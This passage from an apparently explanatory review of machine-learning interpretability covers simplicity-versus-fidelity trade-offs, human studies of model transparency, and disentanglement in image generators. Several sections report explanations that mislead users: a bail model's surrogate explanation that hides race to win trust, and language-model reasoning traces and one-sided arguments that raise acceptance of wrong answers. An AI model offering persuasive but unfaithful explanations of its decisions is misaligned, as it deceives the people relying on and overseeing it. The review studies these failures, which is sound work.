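*I*(*Z*, *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*, *Z*) and *I*(*Z*, *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*, *Y*)

If the features *Z* keep very little information about the input, they can't keep much about the answer either. But if *Z* is simply the model's answer, fidelity is as high as it can be, and no simpler features could match it. A copy of the answer would therefore get the highest fidelity score without containing any reasoning. Yet DFKI, a German AI research centre, treats a high score in its catalogue of measures as a sign that the explanation reflects the model's relevant reasoning.

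Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tried the measure on a decision tree that identifies which medieval scribe copied a page of a Bible. Sorting the page measurements into ranges cut *I*(*X*, *Z*) from 8.80 to 0.92, but *I*(*Z*, *Y*) only from 0.49 to 0.41. The theorem didn't require even this small loss, since 0.92 is still well above 0.49. Replacing three random measurements with a meaningless value raised *I*(*Z*, *Y*) slightly, from 0.49 to 0.51. The true value can't rise this way, so the increase must be an estimation error. In the case they examined closely, LIME's explanation was worse with the random replacements than with the ranges, although the random replacements had the higher fidelity score.

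*Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2020) presents ClaDec, a method that trains a second network, a decoder, to turn the activations of one layer of a classifier back into an image. This image is the explanation, and it can show only what the layer has kept. The paper scores interpretability by how closely the decoded image resembles the original, on the theory that people find familiar images easier to understand. It scores fidelity by training a new classifier on the decoded images and measuring its accuracy.

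The balance depends on how they train the decoder. It can aim for pictures that resemble the originals, for pictures that the original classifier labels correctly, or for a mixture. The table shows the results for pictures of clothing. (The formula in the paper attaches the weight α to correct labels, but the results make sense only if α is the weight on resemblance.)

| Weight on resemblance | Difference from original | New classifier's accuracy |
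|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.49 | 88.2% |
| 0.1 | 8.35 | 90.1% |
| 0.001 | 25.4 | 90.3% |
| 0 | 285.5 | 90.3% |

The curve bends sharply after the first step, which raises accuracy by almost 2 points and makes the pictures only slightly less familiar. After that, the difference from the original grows 34-fold while accuracy rises only 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. People cannot recognise the pictures from the last row.

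But a decoder trained to produce pictures that get the correct labels can make each picture look more like its category, which helps the new classifier whether or not the original one used those details. This is even easier with the original classifier's last layer, because it contains just ten numbers, one for each kind of clothing. The new classifier scored 89 per cent on pictures decoded from this layer and 83 per cent on more realistic pictures from an ordinary autoencoder, possibly because the decoded pictures revealed the original classifier's answer.

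The most informative pictures can also lower the accuracy score. When the classifier mistook a sandal for something else, the decoded image showed the sandal's gaps closing until it looked like a sneaker. This helps a person see what went wrong, but it would lead the new classifier to the wrong label and so lower the fidelity score.

### Changing the model to suit the explanation

The bank could also train its network so that simple explanations fit it better. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2020), did this with a method called ExpO. During training, they fit a linear model around each example, much as LIME does, and penalise the network for that model's error:

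prediction error + γ × error of the local linear fit

Their interpretability scores include the error of LIME's explanations on nearby inputs, which most other researchers would call a fidelity score. They compare this error with the accuracy of the network's predictions, so their curve reflects the model's performance and shows little about how simple the explanations are.

On seven regression datasets, the penalty usually made explanations much more faithful without making predictions less accurate. For wine quality, LIME's error fell from 0.033 to 0.0025, and the network's error fell from 0.65 to 0.64. For house prices, LIME's error fell from 0.140 to 0.057, while the network's error rose from 0.14 to 0.15. In one house-price example, the explanation was also simpler, with 7 non-zero weights (after rounding) instead of 11.

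Simplicity and fidelity could improve together here because the network had changed, so the result is consistent with the frontier for a fixed model. It suggests that ordinary training produces networks that are harder to explain than they need to be, at least on small datasets like these.

The score is still a strange measure of interpretability. A linear model with a million inputs would score perfectly, because a linear explanation can match it exactly. Small decision trees, which a person can read in full, scored badly in Plumb and colleagues' comparison because their outputs change in jumps that LIME's linear explanations fit poorly.

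Plumb and colleagues tested whether the explanations were useful. They asked people to raise a model's predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time, with an updated explanation after each change. The 54 participants whose data they kept needed an average of 8.00 steps with the specially trained network and 11.45 with the ordinary one. Twenty-eight found the specially trained network's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary network's, and 15 had no preference. Some of the 11 liked that the ordinary network's price sometimes jumped into the target range, so a less faithful explanation could still feel helpful.

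### Showing past cases

An explanation can also consist of examples, and the obvious measure of its simplicity is the number of examples. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez used this count on rotated handwritten digits. They measured fidelity by whether the network gave each example the label it was meant to illustrate. Fidelity stayed roughly constant as the number of examples grew, so there was no trade-off by that measure.

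Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, use the same count but define fidelity as the completeness of the list. They feed the activations from a language model's next-to-last layer into a simpler method, which produces the final prediction. One such method, *k*-nearest neighbours, finds the *k* training examples most similar to the input and predicts their majority label.

Suppose the bank decides each application by looking at the 15 most similar past borrowers. It can show the applicant all 15, which is complete but long. It can show only 3, which is simpler but leaves out most of the borrowers it used. Or it can use only 3 to decide and show all 3, which is simple and complete but may make the decision less accurate.

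Su and colleagues argue that this three-way choice exists but don't plot the trade-off. They did find that replacing the language model's own final step did little harm to performance. In detecting toxic statements, only 6 of 48 comparisons with the original models showed a statistically significant difference, and 3 of those favoured the simpler methods. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, 13 of 48 comparisons did.

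The explanations are faithful to the simpler method, whose decisions can differ from the original language model's. They also leave out why two cases count as similar, since that depends on activations no one has explained. And if the 3 nearest borrowers all repaid while most of the 15 didn't, showing those 3 would contradict the refusal. Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest examples whose majority outcome matches the decision. This would be less confusing but would hide from the applicant that the closest cases were in her favour.

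A short description of a method can also hide how many training examples a decision depends on. Another of their methods assigns each statement to the nearest of a few clusters, but reversing a typical decision about a toxic statement would require removing 6,377 of about 6,900 training examples. With *k*-nearest neighbours, it would require removing 211.

### Adding detail until the explanation is faithful

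*Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler, 2026) fixes the required fidelity and looks for the simplest explanation that reaches it. The models being explained are short mathematical formulas fitted to data. One language model describes a formula in words, and another tries to reconstruct the formula from the description alone. The explanation passes if the outputs of the two formulas never differ by more than 2 per cent of the data's standard deviation on 200 test inputs. If it fails, the first language model writes a more detailed one.

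There are five levels of detail:

1. The overall trend
2. Each term and the direction of its effect
3. The relative size of the effects
4. Curves and interactions
5. A full account of every term

Of 250 runs, 84 per cent produced an explanation that passed, usually at the second level. Longer formulas tended to need more detail, but length accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the level required (*r* = 0.28). For four of the five datasets, the level varied more between repeated attempts to explain the same formula than between different formulas, so the correlation may be weak mainly because the language models were inconsistent. The formulas also covered a narrow range of lengths, from 3 to 17 symbols.

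The levels describe what is requested in the prompt, which may not match what the language model writes. On a diabetes dataset, formulas that add up weighted inputs typically passed at the second level. The descriptions probably included numbers, because the weights couldn't be reconstructed so precisely from only the direction of each input's effect. These formulas are also short enough for a mathematically trained person to read directly. The results are encouraging for translating formulas into words, but they don't show how much detail a deep network would need.

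### Why the numbers can't be compared

| Source | Interpretability or simplicity | Fidelity | What moves the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odense and d'Avila Garcez | Length of a rule | Agreement with a neuron | Penalty on length, β |
| *Hide-and-Seek* | Share of input hidden | Share of performance kept | Weight on accuracy, α |
| Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez | Little information about the input | Much information about the answer | Choice of features |
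| Schneider and Vlachos | Resemblance to the original picture | Accuracy of a new classifier | Weight on resemblance, α |
| Plumb and colleagues | Accuracy of local explanations | Same score; compared with the model's prediction error | Penalty on local error, γ |
| Su and colleagues | Few examples shown | Share of the examples used that are shown | Number used and number shown |
| Mayrhuber and colleagues | Level of detail requested | Match with the reconstructed formula | Level of detail |

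A classifier could explain its label for a photograph by showing the whole photograph again. *Hide-and-Seek* would give this explanation an interpretability of zero because nothing is hidden, while Schneider and Vlachos's measure would give it a perfect score because it is identical to the original. They acknowledge that such an explanation would be easy to understand but reveal nothing about the model.

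The fidelity scores are no easier to combine. On handwritten digits, *Hide-and-Seek* reports 98.8 per cent and Odense and d'Avila Garcez report 98.7 per cent, but only the second figure measures agreement with the network. The *Hide-and-Seek* formula would give a fidelity of 100 per cent for two classifiers that are each right 60 per cent of the time, even if they agreed on only 20 per cent of inputs. The scores also differ in coverage, since only some of the explanations are local.

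The way some of the curves were measured almost guaranteed their direction. Su and colleagues define fidelity as completeness, so it must fall if their system uses 15 examples and shows fewer. In the M-of-N search, allowing longer rules can't raise the lowest possible error, because the shorter rules are still available. Likewise, the share of formulas that Mayrhuber and colleagues have explained can't fall as they try more levels of detail.

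The slope of such a curve is therefore weak evidence that simplicity and fidelity conflict. Its shape is more informative, because the definitions don't determine how much each simplification reduces fidelity. The rules for the digit network's final layer became far simpler while losing less than 1 point of accuracy, but some other layers had no accurate rule at any length. The horizontal axis is still a proxy for human understanding, and of these seven groups, only Plumb and colleagues tested their explanations on people.

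## Do transparent models and simple explanations help people?

Most of the trade-off curves so far are based on counts of things such as rules, weights, visible pixels or the edges in a circuit, on the assumption that a lower count makes a model or explanation easier to understand. A few research groups have tested this assumption on people. Their results depend a lot on whether people have to predict a model's answer, decide whether to follow it, or notice that it is wrong.

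### Predicting apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size, maintenance fee and distance from the subway.

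The researchers varied only how they presented the model. For some people it used all eight facts, and for others it used two. Some people saw its weights, while others saw only its predictions. The two-feature model is simple enough to work out in one's head:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment but one, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

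The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practicing on ten apartments, each participant with a model worked through twelve new ones. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who could see the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions (*p* < 0.001). Those who saw all eight weights did worse than everyone else, including people who saw no weights, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

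Seeing a simple model did not make people follow it more closely. People shown a model with two visible weights made estimates about as far from its predictions as people shown a model with eight hidden weights (*p* = 0.5). Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. The group with visible weights reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear in the second experiment.

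The last two apartments tested whether people could catch the model's mistakes. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at about $1.5 million. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't (*p* = 0.003). The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. Seeing the weights did not significantly change how closely people followed the model there, but it made their estimates less accurate. People with no model did better on this apartment than people who had one.

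In the second experiment, the researchers divided the prices by ten in case New York's high prices had confused people, and the 750 participants behaved in much the same way. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they heard about the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Relabelling the hidden eight-feature model as a "Human Expert" also made no significant difference.

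The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and half of its 800 participants saw a red warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model when they got no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who got one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the odd apartments because the weights gave them too much to take in. The effect of the warning fits this account, and Bell and colleagues also suspected that extra information had overloaded some of their participants. But the two-feature model has only three numbers. People may also have found an inflated price more reasonable once they could see how the model had added it up.

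The participants were members of the public who saw each apartment briefly. Transparency did help the researchers, who had time to study the model. They noticed the problem with bathrooms by reading the model's weights, and used it to design the odd apartments. A bank's auditor is in a similar position to the researchers, while a loan officer with a queue of applicants is more like the participants.

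### What makes rules slow to use

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity matter. They wrote sets of if-then rules about which food and medicine suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367. Most of the rest had failed the practice questions.

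Participants had to use the rules to predict a recommendation, check whether a given recommendation was correct, or say whether it would still be correct if one fact about the alien changed. The table shows how much each kind of complexity increased the time taken to answer correctly.

| What the researchers increased | Range | Extra time per unit |
|---|---|---|
| New concepts | 1 to 5 | About 6 seconds |
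| Lines | 2 to 10 | About 1 second |
| Items in each line's conclusion | 2 or 5 | About 2 seconds |
| Times a condition appears | 2 to 5 | 1 to 2 seconds (not significant) |

A new concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use as a building block, such as "rainy and grumpy". Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only 8 or 9. The effects of length were statistically significant in just one of the two settings. (This was medicine according to the table of results, but food according to the text.)

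None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, possibly because Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy before speed. In pilot studies, time pressure made people much less accurate, so complicated rules might still cause mistakes in a busy office.

Giving a concept its own name and definition made people 8 to 13 seconds slower than writing the conditions out inside each rule. This is surprising, since writers usually name things to make a text easier to follow. Readers may have lost time switching between the definition and the rule. They also needed every concept to reach the answer, so each new concept added to the reasoning they had to do, and an unused concept might slow people down much less.

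The kind of question mattered about as much as the size of the rules. People took between 9 and 21 seconds longer, and made more mistakes, when working out whether a change would affect a recommendation than when predicting one. A refused applicant usually wants to know whether a change would affect her own case, so it seems better for the bank to tell her which changes would have led to approval than to give her the rules and let her work it out.

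### Rules, weights and points

Counting parts is even less informative when two explanations have different forms. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict the answers of small neural networks using a linear model's weights, a decision tree or both. Weights helped more with judging wine, where the features had roughly linear effects, while rules helped more with judging whether mushrooms were edible, where the effects were less linear. People also found the rules harder to apply from memory than with the tree in front of them. The number of weights that is as easy to use as a tree with 16 leaves therefore depends on the task and on whether people can see the explanation.

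Preferences also vary with people's jobs. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared four ways of writing the same kind of model for loans and online fraud. People in finance and risk chose a "directional" rule in 57 per cent of cases and a points-based form in 29 per cent, while AI researchers chose points in 72 per cent and the directional rule in 18 per cent. Both groups rarely chose the form written as a shortened mathematical formula.

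People answered 92 to 100 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly for all four forms, so the test was too easy to show which was clearest. The paper plots how much easier each form seemed against how much predictive performance it lost. Few trade-off curves plot people's own ratings, but these ratings measure how easy a rule feels rather than how well people understand it.

People don't always prefer shorter explanations. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs and goals. It compared full explanations with contrastive ones, which cover only why the program did one thing instead of another. People preferred the contrastive explanation in some scenarios and the full one in others.

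### Which measures of size have support

These experiments support some of the counts that researchers use as proxies for human effort, but only for certain tasks.

| Measure | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Visible weights in a linear model | Two were easier to predict from than eight, but did not make people follow the model more closely |
| Lines in a set of rules | More lines took somewhat longer, with no significant effect on accuracy |
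| New concepts | Each one took much longer than an extra line, with no significant effect on accuracy |
| Repeated conditions | No significant effect on time or accuracy |
| Pixels hidden, edges in a circuit, bits in a program | Not tested in these experiments |

The result for repeated conditions matters because some rule-learning methods deliberately avoid overlap between lines. Lage and colleagues suggest that the designers of these methods should worry more about length and new concepts.

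The same advice may apply to circuits, because a reader has to learn what each neuron does, much as they would learn a new concept. If so, a circuit with 9 edges between familiar parts could be easier to follow than one with 5 edges between unfamiliar parts, even though the 5-edge circuit would score better on Gao and colleagues' measure. But reading a circuit is a very different task from feeding an alien, so someone would have to test this on people.

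### How much fidelity people need

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how inaccurate an explanation has to be before people understand the model less well. They showed 200 people line graphs with a highlighted region that supposedly determined a simulated AI's answer. The highlight overlapped the true region by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the group. Everyone did 20 practice examples with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers to 20 more.

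People predicted less accurately when fidelity was 70 or 55 per cent than when it was 100, but they did no worse at 55 than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, so this experiment doesn't show whether raising fidelity from 85 to 100 helps users understand the model better.

Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted much better than chance. Some who did predict well described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI was using. People's ratings of the explanations matched their accuracy only in the group with perfect highlights, and not in the groups where something was wrong, which is a problem for anyone who uses such ratings to judge explanations.

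### Describing and persuading

Choosing explanations by how people respond can also favor less faithful ones. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes two ways of making an explanation. A descriptive strategy makes the explanation as faithful as its type, such as a decision tree, allows. A persuasive strategy gives up some of that fidelity to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or ways of thinking.

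Herman counts simplification as persuasion, so a persuasive explanation need not be dishonest. A bank could persuade an applicant by shortening a decision tree to make it readable, or by blaming a rejection on whatever the applicant already expected. Both explanations may score well in user tests, since people tend to understand and trust models that match their expectations. If researchers publish and copy the methods that score best, explanations could drift towards what users already believe, even if no one intends to mislead them.

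Herman suggests separating the two jobs. The bank could first fit the most faithful tree it can, perhaps 40 levels deep, then cut it to 10 levels for its customers and measure how much fidelity was lost. This is sensible, but it relies on a fidelity score that captures what the reader cares about.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that such a score can fail badly. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender but ignored past jail terms and missed court dates. The model was a readable set of rules, so they could show some people the model itself and others only an explanation of it. They asked 41 law students whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

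| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation using race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation using none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation using only jail terms and missed court dates, out of these four | 98.2% | 88% |

The students trusted the model most after seeing an explanation that misrepresented it by leaving out features they objected to and adding ones they approved of. The explanation still matched 98.2 per cent of the model's outputs, because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race.

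Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are too large to put down to chance. The students reasonably looked for race in the explanation, but as in the dispute over COMPAS, the features the surrogate used weren't evidence of which features the model used. The students treated them as evidence despite a warning that the explanations were only correlational. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students ask for explanations by race and gender, only one trusted the model.

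### Explanations written by language models

Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer, so the risk of persuasion is greater. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and a language model's answers to them. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

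One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it writes before answering), and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth group saw arguments for the answer, written afterwards by a different model, and a fifth saw that model's arguments both for and against the answer. The figures are percentages.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found explanation helpful |
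|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 56.5 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 64.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 83.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 72.4 |

"Helpful" here meant that the explanation helped participants understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants gave the highest rating to one-sided arguments from a model that had played no part in producing the answer. The group that saw these arguments also accepted the most wrong answers.

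Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative. Their figures for the traces are more favourable than this conclusion. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. They also write that traces increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but this share was lower with traces (41.9 per cent) than with no explanation (47.3 per cent).

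People shown arguments on both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people shown no explanation, which looks promising. But each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so the fall in the share of wrong answers accepted, from 54 to 47 per cent, could easily be chance.

Other recent work points to the same danger. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people often found a language model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that people who felt they understood and trusted an AI system more also tended to follow it when they shouldn't have.

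### What these experiments can show

Many studies don't measure reliance. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) reviewed 90 studies, of which 60 mainly used surveys and questionnaires to measure trust. A questionnaire can show whether people like an explanation or say they trust the model. To find out whether that trust is deserved, researchers have to include some wrong answers from the model and see whether people reject them.

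Asking people to predict a model's output is a better test of understanding, but it may not show whether they would make good decisions with the model's help. In the apartment experiments, the people who were best at predicting the model were no better at deciding when to follow it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) likewise found that neither people's performance on prediction tasks nor their preferences reliably indicated how well they would do on a more realistic task.

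The choice of participants also limits the results. Online workers with no stake in an apartment, or graduates who can't solve the problem, have little to rely on except the explanation. That makes its effect easier to isolate, but an experienced loan officer may notice when a reason sounds wrong, and may also be more easily persuaded by one that matches her experience, as the law students were.

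Realistic experiments with experts are expensive, which is partly why so few of the trade-off curves include people. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses other language models instead of people to make the predictions. This makes large tests much cheaper, but it can't show whether a person would understand the explanation.

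## What changes when the model generates text or images instead of a label?

Most of the fidelity measures described so far need a single output number, such as a network's probability of refusing a loan. Generative models produce no such number for their output as a whole. A 512-by-512-pixel colour image contains 786,432 numbers, and a paragraph is a long series of token choices. Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI* that existing interpretability methods are often poorly suited to generative models, partly because the outputs are so complex.

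*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* lists recent work that extends feature attribution to multi-token answers. But someone still has to decide what the explanation is about, and this decision can change which explanation is most faithful.

### One prompt, several targets

Suppose a language model receives the prompt "Name a red fruit" and samples a one-word answer from its probability distribution. The table gives invented probabilities for this prompt and two altered versions of it.

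| Prompt | Apple | Strawberry | Cherry | Banana | Orange | Fire engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a red fruit | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name a fruit | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Name a red thing | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

One explanation identifies "red" as the important word, and another identifies "fruit". If the model generates "apple", removing "red" leaves the probability of that answer at 0.5, while removing "fruit" lowers it to 0.2, so the second explanation is better. If the model generates "strawberry" on the next run, the ranking reverses.

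| What to explain | Effect of removing "red" | Effect of removing "fruit" | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer "apple" | 0 | 0.3 | "fruit" |
| The answer "strawberry" | 0.3 | 0 | "red" |
| The whole distribution (probability that moves to other answers) | 0.5 | 0.3 | "red" |
| The chance that the answer is a fruit | 0 | 0.3 | "fruit" |

One could also explain an internal state, such as the activations just before the model answers. Removing "red" might change those activations a lot even though the chance of "apple" stays the same.

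Longer answers are also harder to explain because each token depends on the ones before it. If the model writes "strawberry" as "straw" and then "berry", the best explanation of the second token is the first one, and the prompt hardly matters. Explaining the exact wording of the whole answer doesn't work well either. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the probability of the full text is only about 1 in 38,000. An altered prompt could make a paraphrase more likely than the original wording, and the score would change a lot even though the meaning was the same. Comparing meanings instead requires a person or another model as judge, and the judge's mistakes affect the fidelity score.

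No one has a list of the concepts a generative model uses. If the explanation for aletter's wording is that the model made it more formal, researchers can test whether the letter is formal, but they can't look up whether formality is one of the model's concepts.

Anyone explaining an image generator must also choose which part of the system to explain. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a prompt. One network encodes the prompt, another removes the noise, and often a third turns the result into a full-sized picture. *DreamReader* (2026) observes that research on diffusion models often explains one of these components in isolation. An accurate account of how the text encoder represents "red" could still fail to explain why a prompt for a red apple produced a green one.

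### The case against the usual tests

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that the standard fidelity tests don't suit self-explanations, the reasons a language model writes for its own answers. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions, and the paper gives a reason why each fails for language models.

Because of random variation, the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same prompt, so a difference between two outputs doesn't show that the model reasoned in two different ways. Also, inputs that look nearly identical to a person may not be similar for the model. Removing a comma can change its answer, and adding "Please answer this question" can make it less accurate.

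Deletion tests also assume that the model needs the input to do the task. A language model may instead rely on what it learned in training, and can still predict that a review is positive after every word that expressed an opinion is deleted. It may also refuse to answer if the deletions make the text strange enough.

Asking a model for an explanation can also change its decision, because the request is part of the prompt. Suppose a bank's language model approves an application when asked for a one-word answer, but refuses it when asked for a decision with reasons. Those reasons can't explain the approval, even if they accurately explain the refusal.

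The paper proposes paying more attention to whether self-explanations help people make good decisions, which it calls "actionability". A doctor could treat a model's reasons as arguments for and against a diagnosis and check them against the patient's records, without assuming that they describe how the model works. This seems sensible when the reader can check the arguments. It doesn't help an applicant refused by a bank who wants to know what the bank's model relied on, since a good argument for refusing her might have played no part in the decision. The paper partly concedes this, saying that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

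### The case for keeping them

Random variation makes fidelity harder to measure, but repeated runs can deal with much of it. Suppose the bank's language model refuses an application in 70 of 100 runs, but in only 40 of 100 after someone deletes the applicant's debts. That 30-point fall is well above the allowance for chance, which is about 13 points. Comparing one run of each version would have shown no change 46 per cent of the time and a change in the wrong direction 12 per cent of the time. So the criticism applies to tests that rely on single runs, but not to this comparison of 100 runs of each version.

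A similar approach works for sensitivity to wording. A tester can make several edits that shouldn't matter, such as removing a comma, and see how often the answer changes. If deleting the debts has no more effect than these edits, the test is uninformative, but if it has much more, the debts probably matter. *From Plausible to Actionable* recommends accounting for both kinds of variation, so its advice is closer to improving the tests than to abandoning them.

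Testers can measure how asking for reasons affects a model's decisions by comparing the decisions made with and without the request. They could also ask for reasons only after the model has given its decision. This prevents the request from changing the decision, but the model might then invent a justification.

A deletion test can reveal that a model ignores its input text. An explanation that credits the word "delightful" looks doubtful if deleting every such word leaves the prediction unchanged. The explanation could still be right, because other words may have compensated for the deleted ones, as *x*₂ did for *x*₁ in the three-input model.

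Fidelity is still worth testing, even if the available tests are noisy, mainly because a persuasive explanation can hide a model's faults. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the same reason. Ratings alone would have favoured the one-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment, so they can't replace fidelity tests.

### Separating the factors in a picture

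Studies of image generators have measured some of the clearest trade-offs, but few of these trade-offs involve the fidelity of an explanation. Many of these studies use a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, called a code, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from the code. The decoder generates a new picture when given a random code.

The code would be easy to read if each number controlled one thing, such as an object's size or colour. Researchers call such a code disentangled. The β-VAE encourages disentanglement by training the network to maximise

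E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − β·KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

Here *x* is a picture and *z* is its code. The first term is higher when the decoder rebuilds the picture well. KL measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes for a picture, *q*(*z*|*x*), is from a fixed distribution, *p*(*z*), in which the numbers in the code are all independent. With β = 1, this is an ordinary VAE. A larger β puts more weight on making the codes resemble the fixed distribution.

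Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, explain why a larger β makes the pictures worse. Averaged over the data, the second term splits into two parts:

average KL = *I*(*x*, *z*) + KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The last part measures how much the codes for the whole dataset, *q*(*z*), differ from the fixed distribution. Penalising this difference pushes the numbers in the code towards independence, which helps to separate the factors. But a larger β also penalises *I*(*x*, *z*), the amount of information the code holds about the picture, so the decoder has less information for reconstructing it. If β is too large, the code can't hold the factors it was supposed to separate.

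Kim and Mnih therefore kept the ordinary VAE's objective and added a penalty only for dependence between the numbers. They tested this method, FactorVAE, on simple drawings that varied in shape, size, orientation and position. At a reconstruction error of about 45, its average disentanglement score was around 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the best β-VAE. On pictures of three-dimensional scenes, the two methods' best disentanglement scores were similar, but FactorVAE's reconstruction error was lower, at 3,515 against 3,570.

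The old curve therefore partly reflected the crude penalty. Others have tried to improve the trade-off by changing how the penalty's weight, β, is set. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) proposes letting the code hold more information as training goes on. *DynamicVAE* (2020) varies β during training and reports good disentanglement even with β below 1, which it says removes the trade-off. *L-VAE* (2025) has the network learn β, and still plots reconstruction error against disentanglement for different fixed values of β on four datasets.

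These curves compare transparency with performance. Disentanglement makes part of the model easier to interpret, and reconstruction error measures how much of a picture is lost when the model encodes and rebuilds it. A blurry reconstruction doesn't mean that an explanation of the model is wrong.

### Why pictures alone can't reveal the factors

Disentanglement is hard to achieve reliably, and there is a mathematical reason for this. Suppose a generator uses two independent numbers, *s* for size and *c* for colour, which both follow the same bell curve centred on zero. One can replace them with

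*u* = (*s* + *c*)/√2 and *v* = (*s* − *c*)/√2

The numbers *u* and *v* are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second generator could take them, convert them back to *s* and *c*, and produce exactly the same range of pictures. Each number controls one factor in the first generator, but changing either number in the second alters both size and colour. Nobody could tell from the pictures alone, however many they had, which generator made them.

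Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that if there are at least two true factors, and they are independent and have a probability density, then infinitely many completely entangled alternatives produce the same data. Learning the right factors from pictures alone therefore requires extra assumptions about both the model and the data. The theorem doesn't imply that such assumptions will fail in practice, so Locatello and colleagues also ran a very large experiment.

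They trained more than 14,000 models, using six methods on eight datasets with 50 random starting points for each setting. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent came from the random starting point. A model with a poor setting often outscored one with a good setting because it had a luckier starting point. No rule for choosing the penalty worked consistently across methods and datasets.

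Someone who has only the images also can't tell which runs happened to disentangle the factors well, because computing the scores requires the true factors. Locatello and colleagues tested whether settings chosen on a dataset with known factors would work elsewhere. On the same dataset and with the same score, the chosen settings did at least as well as random ones 82 per cent of the time. This fell to 60 per cent on a different dataset, and to 53 per cent, little better than chance, when the score was different too. They also found no good evidence that more disentangled codes let other models learn from less data.

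### Scores that reverse the order

The first widely used disentanglement score could reach 100 per cent even when a model's code ignored one of the factors. The tester held one factor fixed, varied the others, and checked whether a simple classifier could identify the fixed factor from the codes. Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that got a perfect score although its code ignored orientation. When the codes showed that position and size were all changing, the classifier could identify orientation as the fixed factor by elimination.

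Newer scores avoid this but still give conflicting results. The mutual information gap (MIG) is higher when there is a larger gap between the two numbers in the code that hold the most information about a factor, so it favors codes that give each factor its own number. DCI disentanglement measures whether each number is important for only one factor.

If two numbers in the code both copy an object's colour, DCI gives them the top score because neither mixes colour with anything else. MIG gives colour a score of zero because the second number is as informative as the first. A redundant feature caused a similar conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

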